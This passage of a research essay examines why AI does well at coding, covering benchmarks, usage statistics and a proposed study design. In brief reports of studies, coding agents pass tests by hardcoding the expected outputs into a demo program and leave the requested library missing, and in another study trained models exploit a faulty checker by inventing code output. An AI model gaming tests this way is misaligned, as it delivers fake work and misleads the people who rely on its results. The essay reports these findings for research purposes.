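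Even two working weeks, or 80 hours, is several times the 12-hour horizon METR measured for Opus 4.6 on METR's own task suite. One near-success by a slightly newer model doesn't establish a 50% horizon, and nobody timed a person on gotree. Still, the gap is in the direction Greenblatt describes.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes two explanations from METR. One is that MirrorCode tasks come with a precise specification that the agent can check its work against. The other is that AI companies already train on similar tasks. METR says both may be true. The paper's own test of such factors within METR's suite found almost nothing.

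Data and decomposability could also explain the results. Most of the programs are open source, so models have probably seen many of them in pretraining. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did, so memorisation probably isn't the main explanation, but it may contribute. The many separate tests also let an agent work on one failure at a time, although it has to design the program's overall structure first. Verifiability, targeting, data and decomposability are therefore all consistent with the MirrorCode results, as they are with AI performance on coding in general.

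Comparing MirrorCode with METR's suite can't separate the effect of feedback during the work from the effect of checks at the end, because the two suites differ in too many ways. In a reply quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a participant in the project described MirrorCode as less representative of the tasks in the current suite, and partly solved before it was finished. A more informative comparison would keep the programs and the model the same and change only the feedback.

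### Giving and withholding feedback

Removing the tests from a programming task takes away information as well as feedback. A test shows the agent what the program should do, and running it shows whether the program does it. If performance falls without the tests, the reason may be that the agent knew less about the task, not that it lost feedback. One solution is to show two groups of agents the same tests and let only one group run them.

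*Building to the Test* (2026) varied whether coding agents had access to the tests and kept every other input identical. The agents were supposed to write a library, a package of code for other programs to use. Without the tests, they built too little of it. When they could see the tests as they worked, they passed them by writing the expected behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration program, and left the library unused or missing. A higher score therefore didn't mean that the agents had delivered the library. A study that gives an agent a set of tests and then grades it on the same tests will overstate the value of feedback.

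Feedback also affects which problems an agent notices. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) studied how agents update tests after a program changes. Some old tests fail after the change, while stale tests still pass but no longer check the right behaviour. In one case, all three agent setups shown repaired the three failing tests. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, also wrote a new test, then stopped when every test passed and the tests covered enough of the code. It missed a stale test that removed line breaks before comparing results, which hid a change in formatting. A plausible reason is that the stale test didn't fail, but stale tests may also be harder to find in themselves, because an agent has to understand what the change was for.

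The ten-step example assumed that the agent notices its errors. *FeatureArc* (2026), which tests agents on features that develop over several stages, found that after a failed stage, agents didn't notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. If an agent caught 5% of its errors in the ten-step task, its chance of success would rise only from 35% to 37%. That estimate is too pessimistic for coding agents in general, because the 94.9% excludes errors that agents fixed before the next stage.

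The agents' own tests were poor predictors of whether their code would pass the hidden tests. Only 52.7% of stages that ended with a passing self-written test also passed the hidden tests. The figure was 71.3% when the previous stage had succeeded and 24.5% when it had failed, so the state of the existing code mattered far more than the agents' own test results. Within the same task and stage, *FeatureArc* found a hidden pass rate of 52.9% when the self-written test passed and 47.9% when it failed, a difference of only 5 points.

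An exact checker can be much more useful, as it was when Sonnet 4.5 revised its Verus proofs. The agent didn't have to decide what to test, and the checker couldn't pass a faulty proof by missing a case.

Agents sometimes fail to get useful feedback even when it is available. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that made eight failed attempts to run one group of tests because it used the wrong command. With the right command, all 31 tests passed. Another agent ran the same tests 22 times without changing its code, until it ran out of steps and failed. A rating of whether a task "has tests" would not capture these differences.

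Observing how much agents test their work can even make feedback look harmful. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that across six models, test writing spanned 43% of the repair process on unsolved issues and 38% on solved ones. The agents also ran each test file more often on the unsolved issues. This is probably because hard issues lead to more testing. Only an experiment that gives or withholds feedback on the same issues can show whether it helps.

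### Tasks with only one kind of feedback

Software development with good tests has both useful feedback during the work and a reliable check at the end, but other work may have only one of these. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Task | Reliable final check for the developer | Useful feedback during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding a program with tests | Yes | Yes |
| Contest mathematics with a hidden answer key | Yes | Little |
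| Predicting whether a known chemical is toxic | Yes | Little |
| Analysing survey data to explain a trend | No | Yes |
| Designing an app's appearance | No | Yes |
| Advising on a company merger | No | Little |

In survey analysis, faulty code crashes and impossible totals are easy to notice, but no program can confirm that the explanation is right. In contest mathematics, the model can catch some errors by substituting its solution back into an equation, but it gets little other feedback. AI should do better at contest mathematics if rewards in training matter most, and better at survey analysis if feedback during the work matters most. Greenblatt's ranking can't be used to test this because it groups survey analysis with merger advice as tasks that are hard to check.

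AI's strength in contest mathematics may be only weak evidence against the large drop that Greenblatt sees when only the developer can check a task, because contest problems are short and feedback matters more as tasks get longer. If each step has a 90% chance of success, catching every error and retrying the step once raises success from 73% to 97% on a three-step task, and from 4% to 74% on a 30-step task. If run-time feedback explains much of AI's advantage in software, the advantage should be small on short tasks and grow with length, at least until tasks become too long for AI to complete even with feedback.

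## What usage data can and cannot show

Benchmarks and experiments cover tasks that researchers chose. AI companies also publish data on the tasks their customers choose, and coding is prominent in much of it. Usage can change sharply while capability stays the same, so this heavy use does not prove that AI is good at coding, although people often read it that way. Anthropic (June 2026) gives examples in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, although Claude's ability at personal tasks stays the same.

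### Coding shares from 4% to 46%

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used language models to classify about 1.1 million messages that people sent on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. They found that 4.2% were about programming. An earlier study, *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023), found a programming share of 19.9% in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share.

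The first Economic Index report, in early 2025, matched 37% of Claude conversations to computer and mathematical occupations. Anthropic (January 2026) and Anthropic (March 2026) continue the series for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The January report also covers Anthropic's API, which lets other software send requests to Claude.

| Users and period | What counts as coding | Share |
|---|---|---|
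| ShareGPT, 2023 | Coding assistance | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT consumer plans, 2024–25 | Programming | 4.2% |
| Claude.ai, March 2025 | Computer and mathematical tasks | 40% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | Computer and mathematical tasks | 34% |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | Computer and mathematical tasks | 35% |
| Anthropic's API, August 2025 | Computer and mathematical tasks | 44% |
| Anthropic's API, November 2025 | Computer and mathematical tasks | 46% |
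| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Code or technical work as the main output | About a sixth |

The last row does not show a collapse in coding. For the June report, Anthropic began classifying conversations by what Claude produced, so a conversation that explains a bug may count as an explanation rather than as coding. The figure also leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Small changes elsewhere in the table also mean little, because another chapter of the January report puts the API share for November at 52%. That differs from the table's figure by 6 points, three times the rise since August.

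Microsoft's 2025 study of its Copilot assistant is harder to place in the table because it sorts conversations by O\*NET work activities, which don't translate directly into a coding share. Part of the ChatGPT study uses the same activities. In ChatGPT, "working with computers" accounts for 4.9% of messages, but a request for code could also fall under solving problems or thinking creatively.

Comparing ChatGPT's 4.2% with Claude's 37% exaggerates the gap in programming use, because the first Economic Index report counted only conversations that might involve an occupational task. Chatterji and colleagues put programming at 33% of work-related Claude conversations. In ChatGPT, Technical Help, which covers programming, calculation and data analysis, fell from 18% of work-related messages in July 2024 to just over 10% a year later. Programming's share of work-related use is therefore at least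 twice as high for Claude as for ChatGPT.

Chatterji and colleagues think part of the gap arises because the two products attract different types of users. A small difference in quality could be enough to separate these users. *State of AI* (2026) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and found that modest changes in quality or speed can shift the companies' shares of programming requests from week to week. OpenAI's share there rose from about 2% to 8% between July and November 2025. If developers choose the best coding model available, a company's share of their requests shows how its models compare with its rivals' models, but not how good any of them are.

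### A mixture of users

Suppose developers are a share d of a product's users, and everyone sends the same number of requests. Developers devote 60% of their requests to code and other people devote 2%. Then:

code's share of requests = 0.60 × d + 0.02 × (1 − d)

In a made-up example, code is 25% of requests when developers are 40% of users. If the product becomes popular with the general public and developers fall to 10% of users, code falls to 8% of requests, even though the model and each person's habits are unchanged. If each group requested code at the same rates as in this example, developers would have to be about 4% of users to produce ChatGPT's 4.2%, and just over half to produce Claude's 33%.

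How much each person uses the product also matters. If developers are 10% of users but each sends five times as many requests as anyone else, code's share goes back up to 23%.

Real differences between occupations are also large. Technical Help makes up 37% of work-related ChatGPT messages from people in computer jobs, 16% in engineering and science, and about 8% in other occupations. These people have access to the same models, so the differences mostly reflect what their employers pay them to do. Similarly, in the January report, the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in Claude use per person among US states.

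Anthropic's June report includes a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users. Roughly 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. The survey isn't representative of all Claude users, but it suggests that they differ greatly from the workforce. It also shows that we can't infer people's jobs from their requests, because managers were 23% of respondents while management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

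Work-related messages fell from 47% of consumer ChatGPT use in June 2024 to 27% a year later, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the decline continued through December 2025. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up and found that most of the decline to mid-2025 occurred within these groups, so it came mainly from existing users changing what they used ChatGPT for, rather than from a change in the mix of users.

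### Code that leaves the chat window

Technical Help fell from 12% of all ChatGPT messages to about 5% in the year to July 2025, probably in part because programmers moved to other tools. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming was shifting to the API, code editors and agents such as OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) likewise says that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the ChatGPT series to September 2026, excludes Codex and enterprise accounts, so it probably understates technical use.

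Anthropic reports the same movement from Claude.ai to its API, where Claude Code accounts for a large share of requests. On OpenRouter, programming's share of requests grew steadily throughout 2025. Someone who looked only at ChatGPT that year might have concluded that AI was becoming less useful for code, the opposite of what they would have concluded from OpenRouter alone.

Moving to an agent can also raise coding's share of usage without any increase in the number of coding jobs. Claude Code splits a job into many API calls, and Anthropic's classifier labels each call as a separate task. Suppose customers make 90 ordinary requests and have 10 coding jobs. If each job takes one call, coding is 10% of the traffic. If an agent makes 20 calls per job, coding is 200 of 290 calls, or 69%.

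Counting what people type would understate the work done in Claude Code. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 exchanges, whereas the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. If writers switched to Claude Code, their prompts might fall by more than 90% while they published just as many posts.

### The cost of checking

Ease of checking can increase usage even if it doesn't improve the model's answers. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Asking the AI takes 5 minutes, checking its answer takes c minutes, and the answer is right with probability p. If the answer is wrong, the person does the task by hand after all. The expected time with AI is:

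5 + c + (1 − p) × 60

If a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and trying the AI first takes 5 minutes plus c minutes to check its output, then trying the AI saves time on average when its probability of success is greater than (5 + c)/60. This assumes that the person does the task by hand if the AI fails. A programmer whose tests take one minute saves time if the AI succeeds more than 10% of the time, while a lawyer who needs 40 minutes to check a draft saves time only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. If a model succeeded at half of each kind of task, the programmer would use it constantly and the lawyer would not use it at all.

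Verifiability would affect usage even if no developer had ever trained a model with automatic checks, so heavy use of AI for coding can't show that such training worked.

How easily users can check an answer also affects how satisfied they appear to be. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. Technical Help had 2.7 good reactions for every bad one, the second-lowest ratio of any topic, while Self-Expression had more than seven. Technical requests may be harder, but programmers also find out quickly when code fails, whereas someone who gets bad career advice may not discover it for years.

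### Success as judged by Claude

The January 2026 report goes beyond counting requests and estimates how often Claude succeeds. The data come from one week in November 2025:

| Tasks | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Personal life management, Claude.ai | 78% |
| Software development, Claude.ai | 61% |
| Requests below high-school level, Claude.ai | 70% |
| College-level requests, Claude.ai | 66% |
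| Tasks that take a person under an hour, API | About 60% |
| Tasks that take a person five hours or more, API | About 45% |

Software development is one of the most common uses of Claude, but its estimated success rate is well below that of personal tasks. Anthropic attributes such differences to difficulty. The software requests require more specialised knowledge, and Anthropic estimates that they would take a professional 3.3 hours on average, compared with 1.8 hours for the personal ones. The gap may also arise partly because code is easy to check, which makes tasks worth trying even when the chance of success is poor.

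Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded and estimated how long the task would take a person, whereas in the MIT survey, workers rated answers in their own field. Anthropic compared Claude's judgements with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations and considers Claude's accurate only in direction. Claude's ratings can reflect whether a user seems content, but not whether the code failed a week later. They are therefore probably least reliable in fields where mistakes take a long time to appear.

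The results also depend on how people use the model. Anthropic estimates that API success falls to 50% for tasks that take a person 3.5 hours. Extending the trend for Claude.ai puts the same point at about 19 hours. The difference may arise because people in a conversation divide the work into steps and correct Claude as it goes, in which case the 19 hours partly reflects their contribution. It may also arise because each API record contains only one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, so the judge can mistake an unfinished job for a failure.

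Users also tend to bring Claude tasks they expect to work, because describing a task takes effort that is wasted if Claude fails. Suppose a field has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and a model would succeed at 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Its success rate on the whole field would be 60%. If users bring all the easy tasks but only a third of the hard ones, the observed rate would be 75%.

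Suppose a new model succeeds at 95% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, and users respond by bringing it every task, half of them hard. The observed success rate falls to 72.5%, even though the new model is better at both kinds. Anthropic warns that, for this reason, better models may not show higher success rates in its data.

Model choice and user experience also confound comparisons between fields. Among paying Claude.ai users in February 2026, 55% of computer and mathematical tasks went to Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, compared with 45% of educational tasks. Coders may also be more practised users. In the March report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, and about 3 points higher on the same narrowly defined tasks. This could be because people learn to use Claude better,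 or because those for whom it worked badly stopped using it.

### How usage attracts investment

Usage also influences what companies work on next. OpenAI can train on consumers' ChatGPT messages unless they opt out, so popular tasks supply more examples of what people want and where the model fails. Popular tasks bring in revenue too. *State of AI* says the leading labs give programming sustained attention, and suggests that OpenAI's growing share on OpenRouter reflects a renewed focus on developers.

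The same process could benefit other domains. Axios notes that the shift towards personal use could help OpenAI's advertising business. If advertising becomes a major source of revenue, OpenAI will have more reason to improve answers about shopping or travel, which cannot be checked automatically.

Outsiders can rarely observe developer targeting, and usage is a flawed substitute for it in a regression. Usage is also a result of success, so adding it would bring in the reverse causation described earlier and attribute part of the effect of better checks to targeting.

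### Fixed groups and new releases

Usage data are more informative when the makeup of the user group stays the same. In the mixture example, suppose developers fall from 40% to 20% of users while raising the share of their requests devoted to code from 60% to 70%. Code's overall share falls from 25% to 16%. But if the researcher calculates code's share separately for developers and other users, then combines the two with developers weighted at their original 40%, the result rises to 29%. This increase reflects developers' shift toward code, which can't be seen in the overall share.

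Researchers also have to follow people across products, or someone who moves from chat to a coding agent will seem to have lost interest. Anthropic did this for its June survey by linking each person's answers to a sample of their sessions in Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code, but it could not see their use of ChatGPT.

New releases offer another comparison, because people's jobs don't change in the week a model comes out. Multimedia requests, such as making or analysing images, grew from 2% to just over 7% of ChatGPT messages in the year to mid-2025, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image tools. The spike faded, but the share stayed higher than before, so novelty can't be the whole explanation. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the share reached 7.8% after another image release in April 2026. Even so, multimedia had the lowest ratio of good to bad reactions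 in the 2025 study, at 1.7, so new capabilities can evidently attract a lot of use before they work well.

Measuring how users respond to a new model requires samples taken shortly before and after its release. Anthropic's November 2025 sample comes from just before the release of Opus 4.5, but its next sample is from February 2026. Coding's share of Claude.ai conversations barely changed between the two, from 34% to 35%. But personal use rose from 35% to 42% and some coding moved to Claude Code, which could hide a real response to the new model. Anthropic now samples conversations continuously, which would allow a comparison of the same users in the days before and after a release.

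A sudden rise in coding among those users would suggest the new model was more useful for code, provided prices, usage limits and tools hadn't changed at the same time. It would not show whether the improvement came from more data, better training-time checks or a greater ability to correct mistakes while working.

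## Designing a study that could separate the predictors

To find out why a new model is better at code, a researcher has to change one candidate cause and hold the others constant. The five steps below are a way to do this while avoiding the faults of the comparisons described so far.

### Step 1: Choose one causal question

"Does verifiability matter?" can mean at least three things, and each calls for a different experiment:

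- Training gains: how much more does a model improve when an accurate check decides its rewards than when the same practice earns uninformative ones?
- Run-time success: how much more often does a finished model succeed when it can run a check as it works?
- Order of mastery: do successive models reach 50% success on easy-to-check tasks sooner than on matched tasks that are hard to check?

The answers can differ for the same task, as in contest mathematics, where only the developer has the answer key. The order in which AI systems master tasks also depends on what companies chose to train on, so it is more useful for forecasting than for explanation. The researcher should also set the smallest effect that matters, say 5 points, because otherwise a finding of "no effect" could just mean that the study was too small to detect one.

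### Step 2: Build the missing combinations

Few real domains have abundant data and no check, or a perfect check and no data. Researchers can make tasks for these empty cells:

| | Much relevant data | Little relevant data |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can run the tests | Python task | Same task in an invented language |
| Agent can read the tests but not run them | Same Python task | Same task in the invented language |

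This design tests what predicts run-time success. To test what predicts training gains, the researcher changes the rows by withholding the reference answers from the reward but keeping them for the final scoring, so the task stays the same.

An invented language might simply be harder than Python. One remedy is to invent two languages, A and B, and train two copies of a model, the first on plenty of A and little B, the second on the reverse. If A₁ is the first copy's success rate in language A, then:

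effect of data = ½ × [(A₁ − B₁) + (B₂ − A₂)]

If B is 6 points harder for every model, the first bracket is 6 points too large and the second is 6 points too small, so the difference in difficulty cancels.

Once the cells exist, the analysis should look at each of them before averaging. *Where and What to Reward?* has a small design of this kind, in which the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of questions with two kinds of reward. A verifier compared the final answer with a reference answer, while a reward model scored the whole response without seeing one. These are the resulting scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality:

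| Training questions | Verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 29.9 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | 35.1 | 47.8 |

The reward model added 4.4 points with mathematics questions and 12.7 with the broader set. The interaction, 8.3 points, is nearly as large as the average gain of about 8.6, so the average describes neither case. On MATH-500, the verifier was 1 point better with mathematics questions and 1 point worse with the others, although every version beat the untrained model by at least 6 points. *Where and What to Reward?* points out that the reward model may recognise correct reasoning. A study of verifiability that includes an arm with a learned judge therefore also needs one whose rewards carry no information.

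The researcher can vary decomposability as a third factor, for example by letting the agent redo a single step in some cells and making it restart the whole task in others. The researcher can equalise targeting by giving every cell the same budget of problems, attempts and computing hours.

### Step 3: Change the training itself

Testing a commercial model on new tasks still leaves its training history unknown. The researcher should instead start from an open-weight model with known training data and independently vary the errors in the check that grades the model's work, the amount of training text about the domain, and the number of reinforcement learning tasks. Published experiments have varied each of these, though seldom together.

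**Errors in the check.** *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises a check's quality as:

J = share of right answers it accepts − share of wrong answers it accepts

In this theory, the model improves when J is above zero and gets worse when J is below zero. If random errors reverse a share p of all verdicts, J is 1 − 2p. A check that is wrong 20% of the time still has a J of 0.6, so the model should learn more slowly but reach a similar level.

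*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) describes an experiment that roughly fits this design. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python exercises and reversed all the test results for some problems. The model trained without reversals scored 89.0%. Compared with that score, the loss was under 1 percentage point at error rates up to 20%, about 2 points at 30%, and much larger from 40%. The 95% interval at the 20% rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss at that rate could be larger than the measured one.

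Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They re-examined the "wrong" answers that Shao and colleagues had used as rewards and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because they were right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the rest was 8–10% less accurate than when trained on correct answers, and no better than when rewarded for any answer in the required box. They also corrected 372 of 600 human-written examples in a database-query task. Models trained on the uncorrected set were 5.7–12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected set.

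The kind of error probably explains much of the disagreement. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, so the errors tended to average out. A faulty answer key repeats the same error every time, so the model can learn it.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested errors that a model can exploit. Models were trained to add and subtract decimals, with a check that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning properly but stopped improving early. When it was "python", they wrote code they could not run and made up its output, and their performance fell to almost zero. In another version, the check accepted near misses. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so J had fallen close to zero, and learning stalled. A researcher therefore has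 to vary the type of error as well as its rate, and measure J throughout training.

**Domain data.** Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of their models' training data. They generated arithmetic problems from graphs of linked quantities, then set the same kind of problem in different stories, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. One story was common in pretraining, while the other was rare and appeared only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both stories equally, in problems with up to 20 operations.

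When the rare story made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the later rewards did not produce the skill in that story. At 1%, the models could solve even its 20-operation problems at least once in 128 attempts. The rewards were equally accurate throughout, so this is strong evidence that a check needs some relevant pretraining data to be effective. But the models had only 100 million weights and were trained only on these problems, so the 1% threshold shouldn't be expected to hold elsewhere.

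Increasing the **number of tasks** can mean adding more attempts at the same problems, more problems of one kind, or more kinds of problem. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticizes researchers for calling all three "environment scaling", but the distinction affects the results. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that in mathematics the total volume of training mattered more than the number of different problems. *RLVE* (2025) found that performance on 50 kinds of problem the models had not practised rose with the variety of training environments, and argues that more problems from the same environments are not enough.

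*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full design. The study varied the number of problems from 8 to 2,048 and the share of wrong answer keys from 0 to 90%, in domains that pretraining had covered well or badly. Qwen models did almost as well in mathematics with 8 problems as with 2,048. Llama models needed at least 512 to improve much on new problems, and got worse once half the answer keys were wrong.

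Qwen and Llama differ in more than their data, so Rahman and colleagues also varied the training of a single Llama model. The model needed fine-tuning on worked reasoning to succeed when it had few problems to train on or when rewards were faulty, and extra mathematical pretraining increased the benefit. A study that added domain text without worked reasoning might therefore underestimate how much data can help. Rahman and colleagues studied scarce problems and faulty rewards separately, so it remains unclear whether more problems can make up for less reliable rewards.

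A first full crossing could have eight arms, each combining an accurate or uninformative check, little or much domain text, and few or many kinds of problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) is a good model for keeping the arms comparable. It ran all its reward arms at once on identical hardware, with the same data order and random seed. The prompts must also match. Mao and colleagues replaced mathematics questions with random word fragments and gave random rewards. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompts kept the usual instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never passed 23% without it.

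### Step 4: Calculate the sample size

The number of tasks should come from a calculation, because a small study will probably miss a moderate effect. For two independent groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of tasks per group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To tell 60% from 50%:

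n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385

A slightly different version of the formula gives 388, so about 390 is a sensible target. That assumes unrelated tasks. If they come in families of 20, such as variants of one program, and results within a family correlate at 0.2, the earlier clustering formula gives a design effect of:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8

The study then needs 390 × 4.8 ≈ 1,900 tasks per group, or 95 families. Detecting a 10-point interaction takes four times as many tasks in total, because an interaction is a difference between two differences.

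Attempting each task under both conditions requires far fewer tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds on 20% of tasks only with the check and on 10% only without it. The difference is again 10 points, but the required number of tasks is now 7.85 × (0.30 − 0.01) / 0.01, or about 230. If the differences correlate at 0.05 within families, this rises to about 450.

Repeating a task many times doesn't replace having more tasks. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) had 468 pairs of results per model but only 36 tasks. When its analysis treated the task as the unit, the original power calculation no longer applied, and the smallest detectable difference in correctness ranged from 3 to 21 points across models.

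A training experiment also needs enough training runs. The final scores of four clean runs by Plesner and colleagues had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With that much variation, detecting a 1-point difference between two kinds of reward would take 2 × 7.85 × 1.3², or about 27 runs per arm. At their 64 GPU-hours per run, a single comparison would take about 3,500 GPU-hours, so most groups could detect only larger effects.

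### Step 5: Fix the analysis in advance

The researcher should pre-register the hypotheses, task ratings, exclusions and main test before collecting the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes also committing to a rule for choosing the confirmatory model from future releases, because a prompt tuned to give a certain result on today's model often fails to do so on the next one.

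The main analysis should calculate standard errors by family and include the interaction between checks and data, which Zhang and colleagues' results make likely. It should also leave some whole domains out of the fitting and predict their results, to test whether the pattern carries over.

Random assignment deals with developer targeting inside the training experiment. A comparison of commercial models needs a sensitivity analysis, which asks how strong unmeasured targeting would have to be to explain the result away. One measure is the robustness value, which *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) credits to Cinelli and Hazlett. If t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error and df the degrees of freedom, then:

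f = |t| / √df

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

With 95 families per group, a regression on the family averages has 188 degrees of freedom. At 80% power, the expected t is about 2.8, which gives an f of 0.204 and a robustness value of 0.18. Targeting could then reduce the estimate to zero if it explained 18% of the remaining variation in both verifiability and success. Something as important as a company's training budget could easily explain that much. The researcher can compare the 18% with the share explained by a measured proxy for targeting, such as whether companies advertise results on similar tasks.

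### Results that would count against each explanation

The plan should also state which results would weaken each explanation:

| Explanation | Change | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training-time checks | Replace accurate rewards with random ones | Gains on new tasks are about the same |
| Run-time checks | Stop the agent from running tests it can read | Success on long tasks hardly falls |
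| Data abundance | Add much more text about the domain before reinforcement learning | Neither the starting score nor the later gain rises |
| Developer targeting | Give strong and weak domains equal text, problems and attempts | The gap between them stays as large |
| Decomposability | Make the agent restart after an error instead of redoing one step | Success on long tasks hardly falls |

Results count as "about the same" only if the interval excludes the smallest effect chosen at the start. The study also has to test each explanation where it predicts an effect. For example, a null result in a language the model has never seen would be weak evidence against training-time checks as the explanation.

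A predictor can have a real effect and still explain little of why AI is better at one domain than another. Suppose that raising J from 0 to 1 adds 12 points, linearly, and that the checks in two domains have J values of 0.9 and 0.65. If the gap between the domains is 30 points, better checking accounts for only 3 of them, and most of the gap has another cause.

### From small models to commercial ones

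The main weakness of this plan is that researchers can afford to retrain only fairly small models, which may respond differently from the systems people use. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion weights to answer questions using a search tool. In every run, rewarding only exact answers, the usual method, worked worse than giving partial credit, even when the final test counted only exact answers. The paper concludes that small models need their own reward designs. A weak effect of exact checks in a small model might therefore disappear or grow in a large one.

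*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that on harder problems, the benefit of reinforcement learning depended more on the composition of the pretraining data than on model size. But its main model had 1 billion weights, far below the commercial range.

Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show how the effects change with size, and larger open models are becoming available. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model released with its data mixtures, training code and saved versions from every major stage, so a researcher could change one stage and keep the rest. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports the amount of data at each stage for a family of open models, the largest with 375 billion weights. Most academic groups could not retrain a model that size, but they could try shorter interventions on it.

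Even a steady trend across open models would not show what a commercial model was trained on, and neither do general descriptions of training. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, credits them for listing the stages of training, explaining the purpose of each, and releasing code that outsiders can run. A developer could do all of this without revealing whether it used a hundred legal training tasks or a million.

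Four disclosures would help most:

- the share of pretraining text by domain;
- the number of reinforcement learning problems and attempts by domain, with the date each domain was added;
- the kind of reward in each domain, and how often it disagrees with experts;
- scores on a fixed set of tasks before and after each stage.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) shows that developers can disclose some of this information. It describes using fixed rules to check logic, code and instruction following, model-based checks for science and mathematics, and a model that compares answers for work without a checkable result. It also reports the amount of data by domain in the first stage of fine-tuning. Companies that keep exact numbers secret could publish ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 problems, or give the figures to an outside auditor. Even rough ranges would let researchers include developer targeting as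 a measured variable in a regression.
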